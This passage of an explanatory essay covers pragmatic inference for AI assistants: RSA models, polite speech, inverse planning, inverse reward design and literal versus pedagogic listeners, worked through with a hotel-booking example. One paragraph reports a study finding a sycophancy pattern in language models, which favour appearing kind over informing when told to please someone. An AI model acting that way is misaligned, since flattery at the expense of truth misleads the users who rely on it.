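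With the weights from the three-hotel example (1, 0.55 and 0.25), the average weight on quiet is 0.45 under the priors. It rises to 0.58 after the volunteered remark, but only to 0.46 after the prompted one.

### Where the chances come from

The speaker equation can explain why one user would be more likely than another to make the remark, but not if ⟦u⟧(s) can only be true or false. Nearly everyone would agree that somewhere quiet would be nice, so the remark would be true under all three readings and a literal listener would learn nothing from it. Scontras and colleagues note that the equations work just as well with degrees of truth. If the remark fits the exhaustive reading to degree 0.9, the salient reading to 0.6 and the incidental reading to 0.1, a literal listener with equal priors assigns the three readings probabilities of about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06.

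The model also needs an alternative to the remark. The simplest is saying nothing about noise, which has zero cost and leaves the literal listener at one-third for each reading. With a cost of 0.52 for the remark and α set to 1, a user who cares most about quiet scores the remark at 0.375 × exp(−0.52), or about 0.22, and silence at 0.33. The chance that this user makes the remark is therefore 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.33), or 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the exhaustive reading and 0.1 for the incidental one. These settings were chosen to reproduce the stipulated chances, but changing them one at a time shows what each term does.

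| Change to the speaker | Chance of the remark (exhaustive / salient / incidental) | Posterior (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.62 / 0.19 |
| The remark costs nothing | 0.63 / 0.53 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.60 / 0.22 |
| Silence costs 3.6 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.44 / 0.45 |
| α is 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.14 / 0.51 / 0.35 |
| α is 2 | 0.50 / 0.31 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.69 / 0.03 |
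| The user could also say "All I care about is quiet" | 0.26 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.68 / 0.21 |

A question can reasonably be modeled as a penalty on silence, since ignoring a question is awkward. Adding this penalty alone nearly reproduces the probabilities assumed for the prompted remark. Removing the penalty for making the remark has a similar but smaller effect, because users who care little about noise then have one less reason to leave it out.

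Besides utterance cost, people may leave something unsaid because it didn't come to mind. Scontras and colleagues describe a variant in which some utterances come to mind more easily than others. They don't scale this term by α, because a more rational speaker wouldn't necessarily say whatever occurs to them first. The variant suits hotel requests well, because it covers both the user who repeats a "quiet area" label from the screen and the one who cares about price but didn't think of it while typing.

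The question under discussion also affects the chances, because it determines which differences the speaker needs to convey. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) gives an example in which Alex may have eaten from zero to four cookies. If someone says "Alex ate some of the cookies" and the question is whether Alex ate them all, the pragmatic listener gives about a 6% chance that all four are gone. If the question is whether Alex ate any, "some" and "all" answer it equally well, and the chance rises to about 14%. Similarly, the assistant should infer less from the lack of stronger wording if the user was answering "Would anything make the stay a little nicer?"

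### When a hedge hides a strong preference

The basic speaker wants only to inform. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added two other motives, so that the speaker scores an utterance as follows:

U(u) = ω₁ · informational + ω₂ · social + ω₃ · presentational − C(u)

The informational term is the usual one, except that this speaker reasons about a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one. The social term measures how pleased the listener would be with what they infer. The presentational term measures how far the utterance makes the speaker look the way they want to look, for instance both honest and kind. Each ω is how much that motive matters to the speaker. The listener has to infer the speaker's motives as well as the facts. For example, a listener whose friend calls their poem amazing has to judge both how good the poem is and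 how much the friend is trying to be kind.

Yoon and colleagues gave 202 participants scenarios in which Bob asks Ann what she thinks of something he has made, such as a poem. Each scenario gave Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her aim, which was to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose whether she would describe it as "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", or use the negation of one of these. When Ann had a low opinion and wanted to be both informative and kind, participants tended to choose phrases such as "It wasn't terrible".

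The full model explained 97% of the variation in these choices, compared with 83% for a model with only the informational motive. A model that dropped only the social motive still explained 96%, but a statistical comparison that penalizes extra flexibility favored the full model by a factor of more than 50,000. Only the full model predicted the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the poem deserved zero hearts.

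By the same reasoning, "would be nice" may come from a user who cannot sleep near traffic but doesn't want to sound demanding. In the basic model, the availability of the blunt alternative "All I care about is quiet" lowers the chance that a user who cares only about quiet would make the mild remark from 0.50 to 0.26. If politeness makes the user reluctant to say the blunt sentence, that chance rises back towards 0.50. The more polite the assistant thinks the user is, the less it should treat mild wording as evidence of a weak preference.

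The poem study is only indirect evidence for this, because it concerned feedback that might hurt someone, unlike a hotel request. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) is closer to this case. It models speakers who hold strong opinions but aren't sure that the listener shares them, and who may call an election result "interesting" when they find it amazing. Three experiments supported the model's general predictions. But these speakers hedge to avoid a clash of opinions, and a user has little reason to expect one with an assistant over a quiet hotel, though they might have more reason to worry if their boss is in the room when they dictate the request.

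### Language models as speakers and listeners

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also used the polite-speaker model to measure how language models balance these motives, in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They gave similar scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated which motives would best explain the answers. The versions that reasoned before answering projected more concern for being informative, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, and by more than they shifted people's.

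Murthy and colleagues predicted that sycophancy, meaning flattery at the expense of truth, would show up as a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on informing the listener and on actually pleasing them. They found this pattern when they told the models to make someone feel good. In smaller open models, most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

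That study treats language models as speakers, but an assistant reading a hotel request is a listener. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, compared the two roles in 12 models, using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognized that these sentences are odd, and most accepted them more readily when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

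Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker could say in various states of mind and, separately, what state of mind each sentence could come from. In an RSA model, the second set of answers follows from the first. The language models' answers did not match in this way, and mismatches were more frequent when the models reasoned before answering. For example, the models answered that a speaker who has evidence of rain but believes it is dry would say only that it isn't raining, yet they also attributed the odd sentence to such a speaker. Their written reasoning suggests that they applied a recalled rule about the paradox.

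A language model may therefore interpret "would be nice" sensibly in familiar cases without working out what else the user could have said. It might then fail to distinguish a remark the user volunteered from one the model had just prompted, although the study did not test requests.

### How far to trust the numbers

The answer depends on which alternatives the modeler lists, which is a fair criticism of the model. Degen writes that RSA "simply is not a theory of alternatives", and Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way of choosing them. Suppose the hotel user, who could already say "All I care about is quiet", could also say "Quiet matters most, but price and location count too". If this longer sentence takes no more effort to say than the mild remark, most users who care chiefly about quiet would choose it instead. A user who makes only the mild remark is then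 less likely to be one of them, and the probability of the incidental reading rises to 0.32.

Degen answers a similar puzzle about "some" and "some but not all" by giving longer alternatives a higher cost. Adding 2 to the cost of the longer hotel sentence brings the probability of the incidental reading back down to 0.23, but that cost is a guess, as the set of alternatives was. It is better to choose the alternatives using data. Degen cites experiments in which people's choices justified adding number words and "few" to the alternatives for "some", contrary to the traditional lists.

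Language models could propose alternatives for open-ended requests, where no modeler could list them by hand. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model generates possible utterances and, in further calls, estimates how well each fits the context. The system then uses Bayesian reasoning to sample one. But Murthy and colleagues found it hard to get smaller models to produce a set of utterances that covered the full range of opinions.

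The rationality parameter is harder to defend on principle. Scontras and colleagues say that its value generally has no direct theoretical meaning and that researchers usually fit it to data, with most values falling between 0 and 20. In the hotel example, raising it just from 0.5 to 2 cuts the probability of the incidental reading from 0.35 to 0.03. A single value is also unlikely to suit every user. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares children and adults as speakers and reports that listeners interpret messages differently depending on how well they think the speaker reasons. The value should probably be lower for a user typing with one thumb on a train than for one drafting a careful brief.

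Nobody has measured the priors for people who use assistants. If 80% of users gave quiet no special weight, 15% cared most about it and 5% cared about nothing else, the volunteered remark would leave the incidental reading at 0.48 and the salient reading at 0.36. The remark would be equally strong evidence, but the salient reading would start from a lower prior. Researchers can measure priors, as Frank and Goodman did with the unknown word, and a hotel service could ask a sample of its customers to trade quiet against price. Until someone does, it is sensible to check whether the conclusion holds under several priors, as Scontras and colleagues recommend.

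An assistant should also be ready to doubt its priors when a user says something surprising. Degen describes a model in which the listener considers that the situation may be abnormal, and thinks this more likely when the utterance is less expected. If everyone knows that Alex always finishes the cookies, "Alex ate some of the cookies" suggests that something was different this time. Likewise, a user who asks for a room beside the lift may not be a typical traveller.

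A more basic difficulty is that the speaker in these equations knows the state they are trying to convey, but real users may overlook some of what matters to them, as did the students Bond and colleagues studied. Scontras and colleagues describe versions for an uncertain speaker, who chooses words to match their beliefs. But a user who has forgotten about price has no belief about it to convey, so the assistant still has to supply that criterion from its priors.

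The exact posteriors are therefore not very reliable. The comparison between the volunteered and the prompted remark is more reliable, because it depends only on the plausible assumption that a question gives nearly everyone a reason to mention noise.

### The communication prior

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed using similar reasoning to help AI systems act on what people mean. When someone says "I want X", the system would treat the words as evidence of what the person means rather than take them literally. It would start by assuming that the person chose those words to communicate, an assumption Wentworth calls a communication prior.

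The simplest version resembles RSA but has no message cost and no randomness. The listener makes a literal guess, then keeps only the meanings for which the speaker's message was the best one available. The listener can repeat this step, each time assuming the speaker anticipated the previous round. In the hotel example, a user who gives quiet no special weight would do better to say nothing, since the remark would mislead a literal listener. This version therefore rules out the incidental reading after the first step, whatever its prior. That is a bad result when people write "nice quiet hotel" out of habit, and it shows why RSA allows speakers to choose imperfectly.

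Wentworth accepts that people don't choose words this carefully and says that alignment would need a realistic model of how they actually choose them. The proposal is also broader than RSA, since an AI system could treat even its own source code as a message from its designers and try to work out what they meant by it. If the initial code and the model of the designers were accurate enough, the system could correct the remaining errors in both.

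How close is close enough is still an open question, and Wentworth grants that the idea leaves most of the core problems of alignment unsolved. A system that reinterprets everything also has no fixed instruction to fall back on if it starts with a bad model of people. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) use RSA to infer a speaker's reward function from language, and they similarly warn that a listener with the wrong model of the speaker will draw the wrong inferences.

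## Inferring the goals behind a request

In an RSA model, the assistant has to use its priors to fill in any criterion that the user forgot. It can learn a lot about what those priors should be from the purpose of the request. In the Lisbon request, for example, the words "for the conference" are a reason to count location as a criterion.

### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goals by asking which goals would make their actions or words sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a theory of how people understand each other's behavior. Planning starts from a goal and looks for efficient actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the goal:

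P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right is the chance that someone with this goal would act this way in these surroundings, assuming that people usually take efficient routes to their goals. The second is the prior probability of the goal.

In the first of their three experiments, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. The model predicted their ratings closely. In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that was closer through the gap. They inferred the goal partly from the route the dot didn't take, much as a listener in an RSA model infers meaning partly from the words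 a speaker doesn't use.

For the hotel request, the user's words take the place of the dot's movements. Suppose the assistant considers three goals, each with a probability (invented for this example) and a typical weight on location.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of the remark about quiet | Posterior | Weight on location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend sessions all day | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.64** | 0.40 |
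| Give one talk and see the city | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.09** | 0.15 |
| Write in seclusion and drop in once | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.27** | 0.05 |

The remark makes the writing retreat nearly three times as likely as before, but the average weight on location falls only from 0.32 to 0.28. Under the exhaustive reading, it would have fallen to zero because the user didn't mention location. The results differ because here the assistant considers what the hotel is for.

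### The goal behind a question

In 1980, the computer scientists Allen and Perrault described a program for answering questions at a train station's information booth. It considered only two possible goals, boarding a train or meeting one, which made its task much easier than interpreting a hotel request. If a traveler asked when the Montreal train left, the program inferred a plan to board that train, checked what else the traveler would need to know, and gave the gate as well as the time. It could also answer a fragment such as "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" with the gate, because the traveler already knew the rest of the plan.

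People answer questions in a similar way. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), a caller telephoned 950 merchants around San Francisco and asked each one a question. Some of the questions literally called for a yes or a no, although the caller wanted more than that. The table shows the share of merchants who gave each type of answer, excluding refusals and misunderstandings. A fifth is a bottle size. The price in the question was $5 for half the liquor merchants and $6 for the other half.

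| Question | "Yes" or "no" only | "Yes" or "no", plus the time or price | Time or price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5/$6?" | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |

When a caller asked merchants whether their shops closed before seven, 84% gave the closing time, even though "Yes, we do" would have been a complete answer. They seem to have assumed that the caller was planning a visit. Clark argues that speakers choose their words as part of a plan and expect listeners to recognize it, though he found that researchers had so far made little use of goals in explaining indirect requests.

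Wording still affected how often bank clerks answered the literal question. When the caller asked "Can you tell me" the interest rate on a savings account, 16% said yes before giving the rate. When she used the less idiomatic "Are you able to tell me", 34% answered the literal question, and a few of them said nothing else.

An assistant can't rely on its guesses about goals as freely as these merchants did. The closing time was useful whether the caller meant to arrive at half past six or just before the doors shut, so the merchant didn't need to know which, and it did no harm if the caller didn't need it. An assistant that books a hotel closer to the venue may choose a noisier one, and if it has misjudged the user's goal, the user is worse off than if it had followed the request as stated.

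### Why "the JetBlue flight" leaves the price open

The way a user describes an option can suggest which of its features led them to choose it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when the JetBlue flight is also an expensive one. The choice by itself suggests that the user likes JetBlue, likes expensive flights, or both. But the user called it "the JetBlue flight", not "the expensive flight", which suggests that they chose it for the airline. They may still prefer cheaper flights, all else equal, but have wanted JetBlue enough to pay more this time.

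Their model represents a speaker who wants the listener to choose the right flight now and also wants to describe their preferences for later:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the utterance, θ is the speaker's hidden set of weights, and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action models a speaker who finds the best flight under θ and then chooses words that would lead a listener to it. P_reward models a speaker who describes the weights without regard to the flights on offer. The parameter α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, sets the balance between the two. The listener applies Bayes' rule to infer θ from the words.

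An example with invented numbers shows the effect of α. The user can choose between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap American one, and says "the JetBlue flight". Suppose that anyone who wants that flight would call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time and "the expensive flight" the other half, and that the four kinds of user below would mention JetBlue with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0.3 when describing their tastes in general. All four kinds are equally likely at the start.

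| What the user wants | Action only (α = 1) | Reward only (α = 0) | Both (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue, at any price | 0.33 | 0.50 | **0.42** |
| JetBlue first, then a low price | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.33** |
| An expensive flight, on any airline | 0.33 | 0.00 | **0.15** |
| A low price first, then JetBlue | 0.00 | 0.17 | **0.09** |

With both terms, the probability that JetBlue comes first for this user rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and the probability that they like low prices falls only from 0.50 to 0.42. A listener based only on the chosen flight would have lowered the second probability to 0.33, because it would have treated the price the user accepted as the price they wanted.

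Lin and colleagues tested the model on FlightPref, the messages from their booking game. In each round, the players saw three flights, and the one acting as the assistant could either guess which flight the other wanted or ask for a description. After each message, the model estimated the eight hidden weights and used them to pick the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three. It picked correctly 59.1% of the time, a 12% relative gain over the 52.8% scored by a model that learned only from the flights people asked for. A model that used only the descriptions scored 57.8%, so most of the improvement came from treating the words as evidence about preferences.

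For comparison, a model that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would have scored 60.2%. Ordinary conversations may reveal less than that, because the test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best.

Lin and colleagues also noticed that players tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights. This supports the salient reading more directly than experiments on hearers do, because it concerns what speakers choose to say. But the observation is informal, and the players could see their weights as numbers. The weights were also random, so a player was as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one. Lin and colleagues suggest adding a more natural prior, such as that people tend to prefer cheaper flights. With that prior, the assistant would assume that a user who didn't mention price would rather pay less.

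The hardest messages were ones like "i like the cheap jetblue flight", which could express a liking for JetBlue or just identify a flight. An ideal listener that knew when to rely on the action and when to rely on the description would have scored 62.9%, but Lin and colleagues' model used α = 0.5 throughout. The opening hotel request is easier in this respect because the user hasn't seen any hotels yet. "Somewhere quiet" can't identify one of them, so the assistant can treat it almost entirely as a description of what the user wants.

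### The speaker's horizon

A description that helps with later choices raises the question of how much later. Sumers and colleagues build this into their model as the speaker's horizon, H, which is the number of choices the speaker expects the listener to make using what they said. The speaker values an utterance as follows:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the reward the listener can expect from the current choice, and U_future is the average reward from choices in situations the speaker can't yet see. If H is 1, only the current choice counts. If H is 4, unseen choices get three-quarters of the weight.

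In one example, a guide advises mushroom pickers. An instruction names an action, such as picking the spotted red mushroom. A description gives the value of a feature, such as that blue mushrooms are bad. In simulations, a guide with a short horizon did best with instructions, which guaranteed a good choice in the current patch but were of little use in the next one. As the horizon grew, the guide switched to descriptions, and eventually described green mushrooms even though that didn't help with the current patch.

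A listener can judge the scope of a remark partly by whether it is an instruction or a description. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the present choice, so the listener should generalize cautiously. A description suggests that the speaker was thinking further ahead, and therefore that the remark applies more widely. The listener doesn't need to know in advance how far ahead the speaker was thinking, because it can infer this together with the speaker's preferences.

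Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists and produced 2,772 utterances in all. Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see and zero, one or three that they couldn't. Participants mostly gave instructions when there were no further patches and descriptions when there were. The researchers then measured the average reward that different listeners would earn in future patches after hearing this advice:

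| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes one fixed horizon for everybody | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon |
| Knows how many patches each tourist would visit | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the words | 0.94 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that was given it, probably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. Some of them may have advised a one-patch tourist as if there were more patches to come.

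By this account, the assistant learns little about the user's next trip from "Book the Courtyard" and a lot from "I can't sleep with traffic outside." "Somewhere quiet would be nice" falls between them. It describes a feature, as speakers tend to do when they are thinking beyond the current request, but "somewhere" refers to the hotel for this trip. The assistant could reasonably store it as a weak preference that may apply again. It should be more cautious if the user doesn't know that it keeps memories, because that user can't have been thinking of the next booking.

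The participants chose their utterances from menus, which made instructions and descriptions easy to tell apart, but real requests often mix them. Participants also regularly chose true values in their descriptions, although a speaker who cared only about the listener's rewards would often exaggerate, for instance by giving spotted mushrooms a value of +2 when the true value was +1. If users are similar, an assistant needn't assume that someone who asks for quiet is exaggerating to get its attention.

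### What the user had in mind

A user also writes a request with certain kinds of hotel in mind, and their words may be a poor guide to any other kind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in robots. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function leaves out lava. A robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through any lava it meets.

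Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in the context for which she wrote it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given function the better the behavior it produces in that context:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the weights Alice wrote, w* is her true weights, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. The expectation is the true value of the behavior ξ that the written weights would produce in that environment, where φ(ξ) counts features such as squares of grass crossed. β sets how good a designer Alice is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃.

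In an environment without lava, the robot behaves the same way whatever weight Alice puts on lava, so her silence about it isn't evidence that she doesn't mind it. The robot remains uncertain about lava but can still trust what she wrote about grass.

Like the lava, the Convent may be a case the instructions weren't written to cover. Suppose the user was picturing only the hotels around the venue, all within a short walk. "Somewhere quiet" and "somewhere quiet and close by" would then lead to the same booking, so the assistant can't infer from the missing "close by" how the user feels about a journey of nearly an hour. This is a strong objection to the exhaustive reading, because even a careful user who remembered all their criteria would have no reason to mention one that every hotel they could think of already met.

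In simulations on small maps, robots that used this method and planned for the worst plausible weights entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They did so even when they could not recognize lava directly. They would also avoid unfamiliar things that the designer would have loved, such as a giant pot of gold. A similarly cautious assistant would never suggest an unusual hotel, however good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be essential to solving this problem.

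The method is harder to apply to a hotel request than to a robot because Alice's test environment is recorded, whereas the assistant has to guess which hotels the user had in mind. If the user has stayed at the Convent before, "somewhere quiet" may be a hint that they want to go back.

### Learning from what users do

An assistant can often infer what a user wants from their actions as well as their words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses both. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't say how many, but there are three plates, so the assistant should bring three of each.

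CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both parties and expects the assistant to play its part. It works in four steps:

1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan.
2. It estimates how likely the person's actions would be under that plan.
3. It estimates how likely the person's words would be. It assumes that people save effort by mentioning only a few important steps of the plan, and uses a language model to judge how well the words fit those steps.
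4. It updates the probability of each goal, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

Because of the third step, CLIPS doesn't treat an action as unwanted just because the person left it out. In another example, someone asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, while an assistant that takes the request literally fetches only one. Like the hotel's location, the second key is something the user needs for the plan but didn't ask for.

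The researchers tested the system on 30 puzzles with keys and gems and 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Key puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | **0.74** | **0.63** |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human participants who judged the key puzzles averaged 0.67, and the system's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.93. GPT-4V, long since surpassed by newer models, scored 0.29. The assistance results are less convincing evidence, because the system helped a simulated person whose planning matched the system's assumptions. The puzzles also had only four possible goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that checking every goal in turn would not work with many more.

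CLIPS updates its beliefs based on the person's actions but not its own. Otherwise it might infer from its own inactivity that the person must have a goal that needs no help. The same precaution applies to any assistant that learns from a history it helped to create. If a hotel assistant booked quiet hotels on its own initiative for a year, it could mistake the booking history for proof that the user cares about quiet.

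Language models seem to be worse at inferring a preference from behavior than at acting on it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tested this with instructions such as "prepare an apple", which leaves open whether to wash or cut the apple and where to put it. Models received a few examples of what a person had done before and had to infer which of 290 preferences applied. The strongest models made almost no errors in planning one class of tasks when they were given the preference, but their performance dropped sharply when they had to infer it.

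Stating the inferred preference in words before acting recovered much of the loss. A stated rule also carried over to unfamiliar rooms better than direct imitation did. A hotel assistant could likewise start by writing down a rule such as "usually picks a room at the back". The user could then read and correct it, which is much harder when the pattern exists only in the model's behavior.

### Many goals fit the same words

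Any request fits many goals. The user may be attending every session, interviewing for a job at the next stand, or avoiding the conference while their partner attends. Baker and colleagues call inferring goals an ill-posed problem, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine a single answer, and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what people want. An assistant that infers a goal therefore relies heavily on what it already believed.

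More flexible priors can make this worse. Baker and colleagues compared a model in which the agent has one fixed goal with others in which it can change its goal or stop somewhere on the way. The model with changing goals best fitted the participants' ratings in the first experiment. But if an agent can change its goal at any moment, only its latest action is evidence of where it is going. If a user asks for quiet and later asks which hotels are near the bars, the assistant has to decide whether they have changed their mind, are planning a night out, or never cared much about noise. Its conclusion depends largely on how often it expects people to change their minds.

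The objection has less force when the possible goals call for the same action. In one puzzle, a person asks for a red door to be unlocked when there are two red doors. CLIPS can't infer which gem the person wants, but one door leads to both of the likely gems, so it unlocks that one. Likewise, staying near the venue would help someone attending every session, someone being interviewed or someone accompanying a partner. The assistant can therefore give location some weight without knowing which of these the user is.

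That doesn't help when the possible goals call for different criteria. Someone preparing for an interview may want a desk and an early night, while the partner may want a pool. In that case the assistant has no good reason to add a criterion the user didn't mention. Imagining the user's plans in more detail would only make the guess look better supported than it is.

### Whose model of the user counts

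All these methods infer preferences by fitting a model of the user, and different models can lead to different conclusions. A model based on past bookings might show that this user always takes the cheapest room, while one based on what they say would give more weight to quiet. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, argues that there is no further fact we could inspect to settle which model is right, because human values can be found only as parts of some model of people and their surroundings. Steiner therefore proposes using the model that humans think is best.

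This starts a regress. To find out which model people think is best, the assistant needs a model of their views about models, and then a way to choose that model. Steiner considers two ways to end it. The assistant could look for a model that is acceptable by its own standards, so that consulting it again changes nothing, or it could stop after a few rounds, as people do in conversation. For example, a driver who flashes their headlights to tell another driver to check theirs relies on the other driver to work out why. That takes only a few layers of reasoning about each other, and more would change very little.

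Steiner doubts that either solution works in general, because people are inconsistent and nobody can hold a complete model of themselves in mind to approve it. The comparison with conversation is also imperfect, because each extra layer of a conversation gets simpler, while views about one's own preferences may get more complicated with each layer.

For a hotel booking, it is probably enough for the user to tell the assistant whether to go by their past bookings or by what they say now. Most people could answer that without a theory of their own values. If they have never said, the current request deserves more weight than the history. The user may have booked cheap rooms in the past because an employer was paying, and they may be asking for somewhere quiet because they want something different this time.

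## Whether it is safer to read users literally

Any model of the user includes an assumption about how much the user considered the assistant when writing. In RSA models, users choose their words with a listener's inferences in mind, so what they leave out is informative too. Someone typing between meetings may not choose their words that way. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it does more harm to treat a person as a teacher when they aren't trying to teach or to fail to notice when they are.

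### Literal and pedagogic people

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches someone walk and has to infer whether grass is off limits. It already knows that pavement is allowed. There are two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human, H₀, acts only to get what they want. If grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement.
- The literal robot, R₀, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
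- The pedagogic human, H₁, acts so as to teach the literal robot. If grass is allowed, they always walk on it to show this.
- The pedagogic robot, R₁, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

Suppose both robots start out thinking it 50% likely that grass is allowed, and the human keeps to the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability to 33%, because a person who was free to use the grass would still have kept to the pavement half the time. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That inference is far too strong if the human was just on their way to work.

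The name "literal robot" is a little misleading, since it still infers goals. Unlike the literal listener in the RSA model, it considers why the person acted as they did, but it assumes they weren't trying to teach.

### The proof

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human and a robot share, such as how well the chosen hotel suits the user. Milli and Dragan assume that each robot gives the best response to the kind of human it expects, meaning that no other way of behaving would earn more with that human. They ask less of people. The pedagogic human only has to do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, so even a clumsy teacher qualifies. The four pairs then rank as follows:

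U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so with a pedagogic human it does at least as well as R₀.
2. H₁ improves on H₀ as a partner for R₀, or at least does no worse.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so with a literal human it does at least as well as R₁.

The three-hotel example can illustrate this. Suppose that one user in ten cares only about quiet, and that the other nine care most about quiet but also about price, location and breakfast. Pedagogic users always mention the other criteria if they matter, while literal users do so only half the time. A message then arrives that mentions nothing but quiet. The pedagogic assistant concludes that nothing else matters and books the Convent. The literal assistant raises the probability of this from 10% to just 18%, and books the Courtyard. With the scores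 and weights used earlier, the average payoffs are:

| User | Literal assistant | Pedagogic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 0.692 | **0.712** |
| Literal | **0.692** | 0.667 |

The literal assistant does better in the worst case, 0.692 against 0.667. This holds in general, because each assistant does worst with literal users, and step 3 guarantees that the literal assistant does at least as well with them.

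It doesn't follow that the literal assistant is better on average. If p is the share of users who are pedagogic, the pedagogic assistant has the higher average when

p[U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p)[U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)]

The left side is what the pedagogic assistant gains with pedagogic users, and the right side is what it loses with literal ones. The theorem shows that neither bracket is negative, but it doesn't show which is larger. In the hotel example the brackets are 0.020 and 0.025, so the pedagogic assistant does better on average if more than about 56% of users are pedagogic. The threshold would be different if a wrong booking did more harm.

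The guarantee also covers only these two kinds of user, and real people may fit neither. It assumes that the assistant has an accurate model of each kind.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a gridworld, a small map of colored tiles, towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three other tile colors was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Participants knew the rules, and the robots had to infer them from the participants' routes.

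One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. This second group tended to visit several safe colors and sometimes looped over safe tiles repeatedly.

As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot watching people who weren't teaching inferred the rules significantly less accurately than a literal robot watching people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although the pedagogic robot should have had the advantage there. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the pedagogic robot gained nothing from the teaching it was designed to use.

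When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected, so the real teachers must not have followed it exactly. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who had no reason to teach, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who did. Some people in the second group may have ignored the learner or not known how to help.

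This explains only part of the result. In a simulation where 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. This is a better reason for designers to be cautious than the theorem, because it concerns mistakes they can't list in advance.

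### When better predictions give worse inferences

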